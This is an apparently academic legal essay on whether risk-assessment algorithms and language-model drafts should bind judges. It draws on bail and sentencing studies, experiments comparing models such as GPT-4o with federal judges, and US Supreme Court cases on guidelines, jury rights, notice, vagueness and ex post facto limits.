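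The finding of modest effects may not extend to software that drafts judgments. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document generation out of their review, and nearly all the tools they cover produce a score or a short recommendation. They also describe a 1975 study of bail, in which Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni found that judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Judges can evidently rely heavily on advice. They may have resisted risk scores because the scores were unfamiliar or unhelpful, whereas a well-written draft could be both familiar and helpful.

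Officials who are not judges seem to rely more on the software's recommendations than judges do. David Hausman (2024) studied immigration detention, where US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers used a risk assessment that could recommend release. According to Albright's summary of his results, release rates fell by half after ICE removed the release recommendations. ICE changed the predictions at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to removing the recommendations alone.

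Poland contrasts most sharply with Kentucky. From 2014, its job centers used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. A clerk could change the profile but had to justify the change. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, found that clerks changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred. Critics of the system have suggested, among other explanations, that clerks lacked time and feared how supervisors would react. The rate may overstate the software's force somewhat, because clerks entered the interview answers themselves and could have recorded them differently to get a different profile. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to the legal basis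 for the profiling.

### What gives an output practical force

Kentucky judges and Polish clerks could both reject the software's answer, and both were expected to give a reason if they did. The judges rejected it in most cases and the clerks hardly ever did, so the legal rule cannot explain the difference. Differences in their working conditions probably can, though no study has compared the two groups directly.

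The most obvious difference is supervision. A clerk has a manager who may ask about an unusual decision, while a judge is supposed to have no superior except a court of appeal. Kentucky's trial judges answer to voters instead, and elections give them a reason to be strict whatever the software recommends. Stevenson and Doleac note that New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after its reform, and that its judges are appointed by governors, two of whom championed the reform. New Jersey changed much else at the same time, including its use of cash bail, so appointment may be only part of the explanation. A court system can also supervise judges much as a manager supervises clerks, as some Chinese courts do with software that alerts a judge's superiors to an unusual sentence.

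Workload has a less predictable effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from other fields suggesting that it affects how much people rely on automated advice. But Kentucky's judges decided in minutes and still overrode the default most of the time, probably because saying "flight risk" took no longer than agreeing. Time pressure should increase reliance on the software mainly when rejecting its output takes longer than accepting it. It is therefore a serious concern with a forty-page draft judgment, which a judge can sign in a moment but may need days to replace, and a minor one with a risk score.

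The effort of giving reasons works in the same way, as in New Jersey, where judges must explain only departures. Kentucky's law offers a way to measure this effect. A judge who refused release in certain drug cases had to write an order, while in most other cases a spoken phrase was enough. If judges departed from the default noticeably less often in the drug cases, after adjusting for differences between defendants, the gap would roughly show how much force a writing requirement adds.

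## The argument from accuracy and consistency

It makes sense to give an output more force only if following it leads to better decisions than judges would otherwise make. Supporters of binding outputs offer two reasons to think that it does: algorithms predict better than judges, and they treat similar people in the same way. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The algorithm makes fewer errors than judges make when they override it.
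2. A duty to give a legally sufficient reason stops more bad overrides than good ones.
3. The outcome that researchers measure is the outcome the law cares about.
4. Under a binding output, like cases come out alike.

The claim about accuracy depends on the first three premises, while the claim about consistency depends only on the last, because a system can treat everyone alike and still be wrong about them all.

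### Judges and the algorithm at equal release rates

An influential 2018 study of bail in New York City, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, compared judges with an algorithm they had never seen. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent.

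Those simulations are weak evidence about overrides, because an override happens only when a judge has seen the algorithm's answer and rejects it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, using data on 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges between October 2016 and March 2020. A local tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of new crime, and it recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new crime. The recommendations were advisory, and judges rejected 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

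A direct comparison of misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges, since releasing more people usually means releasing riskier ones. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among the people the algorithm would have released, if it released the same share

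Suppose that a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or face a new arrest, a rate of 17.5 percent. The researchers move the algorithm's cutoff until it also releases 80 people, those with the lowest scores. If 12 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, the algorithm's rate is 15 percent, and the judge's discretion has added 2.5 percentage points to the rate. The measure captures only disagreement about who is risky, so a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but accepts more risk by releasing more of them scores zero.

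Nobody can observe what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the city rotated its judges through shifts, so whether a defendant got a strict or a lenient judge was largely chance. Some judges released almost everybody below a given score. The researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 percent to estimate what would have happened if all of those defendants had gone free.

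They found that overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the city had released everyone. This implies that the defendants whom judges jailed were, on average, less likely to miss court or be arrested again than those they released.

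The estimate that nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than chance is much less certain than the others. Its standard error is about 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly 100 percent. The 90 percent estimate is more certain, and it barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The city's tool was a simple points system, and a more sophisticated algorithm outperformed an estimated 95 percent of the judges.

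However, these judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing, held by video, usually lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Angelova and colleagues therefore measured overrides by judges who had not heard evidence or argument from both sides. A full hearing might give judges better grounds to depart from a score, or might only expose them to more misleading impressions, and the study cannot show which.

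The result also depends on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also reported on the randomized trial of the PSA. It found that the PSA's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges working without them did, and favored cash bail too often. A binding PSA would probably have made decisions there worse. Reanalyzing the New York data, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with a statistical model only where they made such mistakes improved decisions, but the effect of replacing them in every case was ambiguous and depended on the policy preferences he assumed.

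The premise that overrides do more harm than good is therefore well supported for most judges in one city using one tool. Even there, the evidence favors binding judges to the algorithm's ranking of defendants but does not show whether they should also have to accept its cutoff, and a binding recommendation would impose both.

### How good the filter has to be

Judges are sometimes right to override an algorithm, and making its output binding would prevent those overrides along with the mistaken ones. Requiring judges to give a sufficient reason for an override is meant to prevent only the mistaken ones. A hypothetical example shows how well this requirement would have to separate the two.

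A court decides 1,000 cases, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. The algorithm gets 200 of them wrong. The judges want to override it in 300 cases, and they are right in 120 of these and wrong in 180. Every right override removes an error and every wrong one adds an error, so

errors = 200 − 120r + 180w

where r is the share of right overrides that the filter lets through and w is the share of wrong ones.

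| Rule | Right overrides made | Wrong overrides made | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited overrides | 120 | 180 | 260 |
| Filter that passes half of each | 60 | 90 | 230 |
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Filter that passes 80% of right and 30% of wrong overrides | 96 | 54 | 158 |

The filter that passes half of the right overrides and half of the wrong ones stops 90 wrong overrides and 60 right ones. It satisfies the premise as supporters usually state it and improves on unlimited overrides, but the court would make even fewer errors if it allowed no overrides. To beat a conclusive output, a filter has to let through more right overrides than wrong ones. With these numbers, a right override must be more than one and a half times as likely to pass as a wrong one.

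A requirement that mainly creates work, such as a long form, may discourage good and bad overrides about equally. It would also hold back the best judges. If the judges in the example were right in 180 of their 300 overrides, unlimited overrides would leave 140 errors, while a requirement that prevented half of the good overrides and half of the bad ones would leave 170.

No study discussed here measures such a filter directly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that evidence is limited on when overrides improve or worsen decisions. Most of the studies they review compare judges who have an algorithm's advice with judges who do not, but testing the filter would require comparing judges who must justify overrides with judges who need not. Court records are a poor source for this comparison because they omit overrides that judges considered but dropped. A court system could introduce the duty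 to justify overrides in randomly chosen courtrooms and compare defendants' misconduct across courtrooms at equal release rates.

Angelova and colleagues offer some clues about which overrides a filter would catch. They looked at what happened after a judge handled the case of someone police had arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the less skilled judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct across the sample. The more skilled judges did not noticeably change. A filter might stop some of these overrides, because no judge could cite another defendant's arrest as a reason for detention. But a determined judge could still give a different reason for the same decision.

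A higher court would probably allow other bad overrides. The less skilled judges were especially reluctant to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact did much to predict misconduct. A higher court would find such reasons hard to reject because the facts are true, the algorithm had not used them, and they sound relevant to whether someone will come back to court. To stop these overrides, the law would have to require evidence that the fact predicts misconduct, and few judges or lawyers could produce such evidence at a bail hearing. The courts could commission the research themselves and publish a list of which facts predict misconduct and which do not.

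The more skilled judges seem to rely on reasons that a judge can state and a higher court can check. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the more skilled ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. They also used conditions such as drug treatment more. More and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, so a high override rate does not identify a bad judge.

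When researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, earlier performance predicted later performance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64. A court system could in theory give more freedom to judges with good records. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on, and defendants could fairly object if the rule that applied to them depended on which judge was working that day. Feedback and training seem more promising uses of the same data.

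A duty on judges would also miss earlier overrides. In the same city, pretrial officers recommended departing from the algorithm in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always toward detention. In *Overriding (In)justice*, an ethnographic study of pretrial officers, Riley (2024) traces their overrides to personal, professional and organizational dynamics. If the law made the final recommendation binding, an officer's override could become the default, and the judge would need a sufficient reason to return to the algorithm's recommendation.

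### Youth, blame and risk

Bail is a favorable setting for the argument because the law gives judges a narrow task. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could consider only facts about a defendant that bore on the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, which is close to what the researchers measured. Arrests are not quite the same as crime because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, many crimes never reach police records, and the number that do depends partly on how much policing an area gets. Missed court dates are measured more reliably.

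Sentencing judges have more to consider, including how much blame the offender deserves. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that Virginia's sentencing tool brought no detectable gain in public safety. Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests they were pursuing other aims. In simulations, following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

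Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, but young people are also more likely to reoffend, so risk tools usually weight age heavily. Slobogin and Stevenson (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, warn that a judge who relies on the score may never weigh the case for leniency against the higher risk. In an earlier draft of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) estimated how far judges' discretion had protected young defendants. The figures are changes for young defendants relative to older ones.

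| | After Virginia adopted the tool | If judges had followed every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | Up 4 percentage points | Up 15 percentage points |
| Sentence length | Up 12% | Up 53% |

A judge may correctly predict the risk posed by a 20-year-old with a high risk score but spare him because he is young and deserves less punishment, in the judge's view. In a study that counts only reoffending, that decision may look like a prediction error. The 2019 draft argues that earlier research may have overstated judges' errors for this reason, even in bail cases.

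That objection has less force against the findings of Angelova and colleagues, who repeated their analysis within separate age groups. If leniency toward the young explained why judges did worse than the algorithm, the gap should have largely disappeared among defendants of similar ages. But at least 74 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm in every subgroup, whether defendants were grouped by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge.

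Judges' other aims are not always legitimate, either. In the Virginia courts where the tool had the most influence, judges were more often lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. A rule that treated every departure as lawful discretion would protect this disparity as well as leniency toward young defendants.

In sentencing, the accuracy evidence could at most justify making an algorithm's risk estimate binding. The judge would still have to decide how heavily to weigh that risk against the offender's age and culpability. A legislature that wanted to bind judges to an algorithm's whole sentencing recommendation would first have to decide how much youth should reduce a sentence and build that into the recommendation.

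### Language models and the "official story"

Testing whether a system gets the law right requires cases with a known answer. Posner and Saran gave language models the materials from two experiments that others had run on American federal judges.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to repeat an experiment in which 31 judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The experiment varied whether precedent favored upholding the conviction, and whether the defendant was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation or was unrepentant and mocked the court. Precedent had little influence on the judges, but they were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. The first version of the paper (Posner and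 Saran, 2025) also describes unsuccessful attempts to prompt the model to act more like the judges.

The second experiment involved a more ordinary dispute. A passenger is severely injured in a car crash, and a court puts her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge must decide which state's law applies. Half the versions take place in a Wyoming court, which applies the law of the state where the crash happened. The others take place in a South Dakota court, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters designed the materials so that this was the state where both parties lived.

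Posner and Saran (2026) report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time. The 61 federal judges did so 52 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, random guessing would have been right about half the time.

Posner and Saran caution that a departure from the expected answer may not be a mistake, since South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgment. Legal realists, who hold that judges decide partly on moral and policy grounds, would add that bending a rule can sometimes serve justice and help the law develop. This is a good defense of the judges in the war crimes case, whose decisions followed a recognizable moral intuition. It is a weaker defense of the judges in the car crash case. They did not favor the more sympathetic party, and their rulings looked fairly random, so it is hard to see what purpose the departures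 served.

In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggested that a model's strict rule-following might be a weakness. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argued that the models learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasons that judges publish, rather than how judges actually reach decisions. Whether that is a defect depends on whether judges should decide cases for the reasons they publish. A litigant who has prepared a case around the published rules could reasonably prefer a decision based on them.

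The main limitation of both experiments as an argument for binding judgments is that the facts were already settled. Nobody testified, so the models did not have to decide whom to believe. The results are good evidence that a model can apply a stated rule to agreed facts. But a higher court can decide a question of law afresh, so there is less need to make the judge defer to the model. The experiments support a comply-or-explain rule more than a binding one. Such a rule would have required the judges in the car crash case to explain why they did not apply the law of the state that the doctrine pointed to.

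### Differences between judges

Even if judges were as accurate as algorithms on average, a defendant's outcome might depend on which judge took the case. Manchanda and colleagues matched similar bail cases in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same result in 76 percent of matched cases, but different magistrates agreed in only about 55 percent. Two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 percent of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. Most magistrates followed a fairly simple pattern of their own, so much of the inconsistency came from differences between those patterns.

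The federal sentencing guidelines offer a test of what happens when a formula stops being binding. Congress wanted to reduce unwarranted differences between sentences, and judges generally had to follow the guidelines until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Researchers have since tried to measure how much more a sentence depends on which judge imposes it.

Ryan Scott studied one federal district, Massachusetts, and found that the judge's effect on the sentence had more than doubled, according to *Federal Sentencing after Booker on SCOTUS Blog* (2010). Yang's *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2013), the first national analysis, also found that differences between judges had doubled. Yang used the random assignment of cases to separate the judges' effect from differences in the cases they received. The published version (2014)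 covers almost 400,000 defendants. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) compared judges within each of 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. It concluded that the growth in differences slowed after 2011, but that the wider differences generally persisted.

These estimates disagree less than they seem to. Scott and Yang compared sentencing before and after the guidelines became advisory, while the Commission mainly tracked sentencing afterward. Together they suggest that differences between judges rose substantially, then leveled off without reversing. Yang's estimate of the size of the rise deserves the most weight because her data are national and she could rely on random assignment. But the importance of a doubling depends on how large the differences were to begin with. If two typical judges had differed by a month, doubling that gap would matter far less than doubling a gap of a year.

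The change from mandatory to advisory guidelines also cannot explain the whole increase. *Gall* and *Kimbrough* loosened appellate review in 2007, two years after the guidelines became advisory. A legislature that wanted more consistency might therefore get part of it by tightening review, without making an algorithm's output binding.

Advisory recommendations can increase inequality. Albright found that white defendants in Kentucky received bail without money more often than Black defendants with the same risk score, and that recommendations of leniency widened this gap because some judges followed them more than others. If the recommendations had been binding, defendants with the same score and charge would have received the same result.

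But people with the same score are not always alike, as the two family assault cases in Harris County showed, and treating them identically would ignore their differences. A binding output also increases the importance of choices made by the people who supply its inputs. If a prosecutor decides whether to charge a shove as a violent offense, and that charge changes the recommendation, two people who did the same thing may still receive different results.

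A table of points at least gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same, but a language model may not. Posner and Saran cite a study in which Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked several models which side should win a legal dispute, using a setting meant to remove randomness. Some of the models changed their answers to as many as half of the questions when asked again. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's perfect record in the car crash case suggests that newer ones are steadier when the rule is clear. Close cases are a harder test, so before making a model's answer binding, a court system should run the same close cases many times, with the facts in a different order and the lawyers' arguments reworded. If the answer changes, two litigants with the same case could receive different binding rulings.

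### The same error in every court

Consistency can make an error worse. The crack cocaine ratio at issue in *Kimbrough* was a bad policy, and before 2005 it applied in every federal district, so a defendant could not escape it by drawing a different judge.

A shared algorithm weakens appeals. Suppose judges wrongly decide 20 percent of cases, and a second judge reviewing the same case errs independently of the first. Both would be wrong in only 4 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If the trial court and the appeal court must both follow the same software, which also errs in 20 percent of cases, the appeal corrects none of those errors. Both systems make the same number of initial errors, but the software's errors fall on the same kinds of people every time.

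Judges' errors are not fully independent, so this comparison makes judges look more accurate than they are. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, both the more skilled and the less skilled judges were about 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other defendants with the same risk score. If that is a mistake, a second judge would often repeat it. Once someone finds an error in shared software, its operators can correct it everywhere at once, while persuading 62 judges to change their habits takes much longer.

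Someone has to find an error before it can be corrected, and overrides help reveal it. If judges in ten counties all depart from a recommendation because it counts dismissed charges, the people who run the system have good reason to check how it treats those charges. Presumptively binding outputs preserve this evidence of errors as long as courts record failed attempts to override as well as successful ones, but conclusive outputs give judges no occasion to object.

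Making an algorithm's output binding can also prevent researchers from gathering the evidence needed to test it. The researchers could estimate what detained defendants would have done only because some judges had released similar people. If every court had to detain everyone with a score of 6, no later study could show that many of them would have returned to court. A jurisdiction could avoid this by keeping the output advisory in a small, randomly chosen share of cases, but it would then be deliberately treating similar defendants differently, which is hard to reconcile with making the output binding for the sake of consistency.

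## Procedural rights under binding and advisory outputs in United States law

Making an output binding changes the procedures that the state owes a defendant. The federal sentencing guidelines show how, because they became advisory in 2005 while their basic design stayed the same. A judge finds facts about the crime and the offender, and the guidelines turn those facts into a range of months in prison. Until 2005, judges had to sentence within that range, with narrow exceptions. Some of a defendant's rights depended on this requirement and ended with it, while others survived.

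Courts now call the federal sentencing guidelines "advisory," but a judge must still calculate the range correctly and explain the sentence. The guidelines therefore work more like a comply-or-explain rule than like advice that a judge may reject without giving reasons.

### Facts that a jury must find

The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to a jury. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a man had pleaded guilty to a gun offense that carried five to ten years, and the judge gave him twelve after finding that he had acted out of racial bias. The Supreme Court set the sentence aside. It held that a jury must find, beyond a reasonable doubt, any fact other than a prior conviction that raises the penalty above the legal maximum.

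That left open which limit counts as the maximum when sentencing guidelines set a lower one than the criminal statute. Ralph Blakely had kidnapped his estranged wife, bound her with duct tape and forced her into a box in his pickup truck. He pleaded guilty to second-degree kidnapping with a firearm. Washington law allowed up to ten years, but the state's guidelines gave a range of 49 to 53 months, and the prosecutor asked for a sentence in that range. After hearing the wife's account, the judge found that Blakely had acted with "deliberate cruelty," which the statute listed as a reason for departing from the range, and imposed 90 months.

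Under Washington law, the judge had a legally sufficient reason for this override. When Blakely objected, the judge held a three-day hearing and wrote 32 findings of fact. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the sentence unconstitutional in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004). Justice Scalia wrote that the relevant maximum is the longest sentence a judge may impose without finding any further facts, in this case 53 months. It made no difference that the statute's list of reasons was open-ended, or that the judge could have found cruelty and still decided not to add any time.

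A presumptive range is therefore harder for a judge to exceed than to go below. A judge can go below the range by finding mitigating facts without a jury. To go above it, the judge needs a jury to find the aggravating facts, unless the defendant admits them. This is why Washington's current law normally requires a jury for those facts.

The federal guidelines had the same problem. A jury convicted a man named Booker of possessing at least 50 grams of crack cocaine with intent to distribute it, on evidence that he had 92.5 grams. Under the guidelines, that verdict supported a sentence of 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice. Those findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge imposed 360 months. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the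 sentence violated the Sixth Amendment. The judge's power to depart from the range did not solve the problem, because the law allowed departures only for circumstances that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered, and most cases had none.

Justice Stevens also wrote that if the guidelines had merely recommended sentences, they "would not implicate the Sixth Amendment." A second majority, which shared only Justice Ginsburg with the first, used that point to choose the remedy. It struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding instead of sending the disputed facts to juries. Justice Breyer reasoned in part that Congress would not have wanted a system that made sentences harder to raise than to lower.

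Defendants gained less from the remedy than the ruling seemed to entitle them to. Because the drug statute allows a life sentence, a judge can still find the extra 566 grams without a jury and impose 30 years, but the judge is now free to impose less.

Suppose a legislature makes the recommendations of sentencing software presumptively binding, and the software recommends 40 months for a burglary with a statutory maximum of ten years. A jury would have to find that the burglar threatened the homeowner before the judge could impose 60 months for that reason. The judge could decide without a jury that the burglar returned the goods, and impose 25 months instead. The jury requirement would also apply to facts entered into the software. If it had recommended 60 months because a probation officer recorded a threat, a jury would have to find that the burglar made the threat.

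Many risk tools would have difficulty satisfying the jury rule because they use facts such as unstable employment or friends with criminal records. In *Cunningham v. California* (2007), the Supreme Court refused to exempt facts about the offender from the rule. Prior convictions are exempt, but a missed court date is not a conviction, and the Court read the exemption narrowly in *Erlinger v. United States* (2024). It has not said whether a prediction, such as a 40 percent chance of rearrest, is a "fact" that a jury could find.

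A legislature could avoid the problem by using software that considers only the verdict and prior convictions, or by making the recommendation advisory. It could also start every case at the maximum and let the judge find facts that lower the sentence, a loophole that Justice O'Connor pointed out in her *Apprendi* dissent. Defendants would be no better off under that design, so the jury right limits how a legislature can write a binding rule but does little to limit the rule's severity.

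### Judges may not presume that the range is right

Defendants lost the jury right because judges became free to depart from the range, so it matters whether judges act as if they are free to. In *Nelson v. United States* (2009), a trial judge had imposed 360 months for a crack cocaine conspiracy, explaining that the guideline sentence was reasonable unless the statute's sentencing factors gave a good reason to depart. The Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, holding that the guidelines are not mandatory and that a sentencing judge may not presume them reasonable. An appeals court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, but only if the trial judge chose it without that presumption.

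The judge in *Nelson* knew that he could depart from the range but wrongly required a good reason to do so, as if the range were presumptively binding. If a statute made a risk score advisory, a defendant could argue by analogy that a judge who says "I follow the score unless I see a good reason not to" has given the score too much force.

But judges can easily avoid this protection. As long as they don't describe the presumption aloud, they can pick a sentence within the range every time, add a few words about the seriousness of the crime, and make no visible error.

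### Notice of an unexpected override

William Burns was a supervisor at the U.S. Agency for International Development who authorized 53 fraudulent payments, totaling more than $1.2 million, into an account he controlled. He pleaded guilty, expecting a sentence within the guideline range. The probation officer who wrote the presentence report for the judge calculated a range of 30 to 37 months and found no grounds for departing from it. Neither side objected. At the end of the hearing, the judge announced a sentence of 60 months, partly because the scheme had gone on for so long.

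In *Burns v. United States* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge considering a longer sentence on a ground nobody has raised must first tell the parties that ground. Justice Marshall reasoned that the guidelines allowed so many grounds that lawyers could not guess which one a judge had in mind, and that a defense lawyer would be reluctant to list reasons for a longer sentence just to rebut them. The Court considered prosecutors and defendants equally entitled to notice. It based the decision on Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, and so avoided deciding whether due process also required notice.

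Richard Irizarry's case came after the guidelines lost their binding force. He admitted to emailing threats to kill his ex-wife and her new husband, and his guideline range was 41 to 51 months. The judge was convinced that he would keep threatening her and imposed 60 months, the statutory maximum. His lawyer objected that the defense had no warning of a sentence above the range. In *Irizarry v. United States* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. The Court reasoned that due process might once have protected an expectation of a sentence within the range, but that any such expectation did not survive *Booker*. It added that the judge can postpone the hearing if a surprise harms one side.

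Irizarry kept the other protections in Rule 32. A defendant normally receives the presentence report at least 35 days before sentencing, has 14 days to object to it, and may speak and present mitigating evidence at the hearing.

Breyer argued in dissent that Rule 32 required notice before any "departure," and that a sentence outside the range is a departure in the ordinary sense of the word. He had the stronger practical argument, because judges could rely on more grounds after 2005 than before, which made it even harder for a lawyer to guess which one a judge would use. The majority answered that defendants were no longer entitled to expect a sentence within the range, but that does not make it easier to prepare for the hearing.

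The distinction between departures and other sentences outside the range has since lost most of its practical importance. Amendments that took effect on November 1, 2025, removed nearly all departure provisions from the guidelines manual. Judges now calculate the range and then weigh the general factors in the sentencing statute. Because *Irizarry* limited the special notice rule to departures under the guidelines' own provisions, the rule now seems to apply to few sentences. The amendments did not change the range's advisory status.

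If an algorithm's output were presumptively binding, both lawyers would prepare their cases around it, much as lawyers once did around the Guidelines range. The reasoning in *Burns* would then favor a warning whenever the judge is considering overriding the output on a ground neither side has raised. The warning would take little effort, since the judge would only have to name the ground and give the lawyers time to respond.

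### Vague rules

Due process prohibits criminal laws too vague for people to tell what conduct is illegal or what sentences are possible. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a statute that imposed at least 15 years in prison on certain repeat offenders. That part counted earlier crimes toward the 15-year minimum if they involved "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another." Judges had disagreed for years about which crimes fit that description.

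The sentencing guidelines used the same words to define a "crime of violence." Travis Beckles, who had earlier drug convictions, was convicted of illegally possessing a sawed-off shotgun. Treating that offense as a crime of violence gave him a sentencing range of 360 months to life, and the judge imposed 360 months. The government agreed with Beckles that defendants could challenge the guidelines for vagueness, so the Supreme Court appointed an outside lawyer to argue that they could not.

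In *Beckles v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Beckles's claim that the advisory federal sentencing guidelines were too vague. Justice Thomas wrote for the Court that the statute fixes the sentences available for a crime, and the guidelines only help a judge choose among them. Before the guidelines existed, judges had almost unlimited discretion within the statutory range. The Court had never considered that discretion too vague, so Thomas reasoned that guided discretion could hardly be too vague either.

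That step is open to doubt, because a vague guideline can be worse for a defendant than no guideline. Justice Sotomayor agreed that Beckles should lose, because official commentary named possession of a sawed-off shotgun as a crime of violence, but she rejected the broader ruling. She argued that a vague guideline gives the judge an arbitrary starting number, and the defendant then has to argue down from "a baseline he cannot control or predict." In the cases she cited where courts had resentenced people without the vague provision, all but one person received a shorter sentence, and the average reduction was more than three years. Those figures came from Beckles's lawyers and did not cover a random sample of defendants, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the range had little effect.

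After *Beckles*, a defendant probably cannot challenge an advisory "high risk" label as too vague, even if nobody can say exactly what it means. The challenge would be much stronger if the label fixed the range of permissible sentences, though the Court did not decide whether binding guidelines can be void for vagueness.

### A change in the rules after the crime

The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, including laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Here the guidelines' advisory status did not defeat the defendant's claim.

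Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when the sentencing guidelines gave a range of 37 to 46 months. When a judge sentenced him in 2010, a newer version gave 70 to 87 months, and the judge imposed 70. The government argued that advisory guidelines were not law in the relevant sense and compared them to a policy paper that a judge may consult. In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four.

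Sotomayor wrote that the test is whether a change creates a significant risk of a higher sentence. Judges must start from the guideline range and need a stronger justification for a large departure than for a small one. Appeals courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Judges do not have to treat a policy paper this way. She also cited statistics showing that since 2007 judges had gone outside the range without a government request in fewer than one in five cases, and that sentences moved with the range when it changed. The second finding is better evidence that the range influences judges, since a sentence can fall within the range without being influenced by it.

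The government objected that if the guidelines were binding enough to count as an ex post facto law, they must also be binding enough to require a jury. The Court replied that the two rights have different tests. A jury must find a fact if the judge could not legally impose the sentence without it. The ban on ex post facto laws applies if a change in the rules makes a harsher sentence substantially more likely, even if the judge could have imposed that sentence before the change.

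*Peugh* protects defendants only partly in practice. The judge must calculate the range from the older guidelines but may treat the newer ones as a reason to go above it.

The decision matters for software because developers can easily retrain a model or move a cutoff after a crime but before sentencing. If an update raises the recommended sentence for the same facts, the defendant has a good argument for using the old version, even if the judge is free to ignore the recommendation. But someone would have to have kept the old version, and the court would have to accept that the update changed the law rather than just giving the judge better evidence about risk. A change in the law is easier to show if a sentencing commission has adopted the software's recommendations than if a judge merely reads a company's risk score.

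### A secret score in Wisconsin

American courts have decided few cases about how much procedure an algorithmic judgment requires. The best known is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors connected the car to a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part. His presentence report included high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from criminal records and from questions about things such as work, school and friends. The judge ruled out probation, partly because of the scores, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

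Loomis could see his answers and scores, but not how COMPAS weighted the answers, because its developer treated that as a trade secret. He argued that the secrecy violated due process. In earlier cases, courts had set aside sentences based on parts of a presentence report that the defendant could not see. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, could correct errors in his answers and in the public records, and could argue that the scores did not fit him. It also noted that outside studies had tested the tool's accuracy.

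The court's other reason was the limited force of the score. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that due process problems would arise if COMPAS were "the determinative factor" in a sentence, because the defendant might not receive an individualized decision. It was acceptable as one consideration among several. The court therefore set conditions:

- The judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.
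- The judge must give other reasons that would support the sentence on their own.
- The presentence report must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minority offenders.

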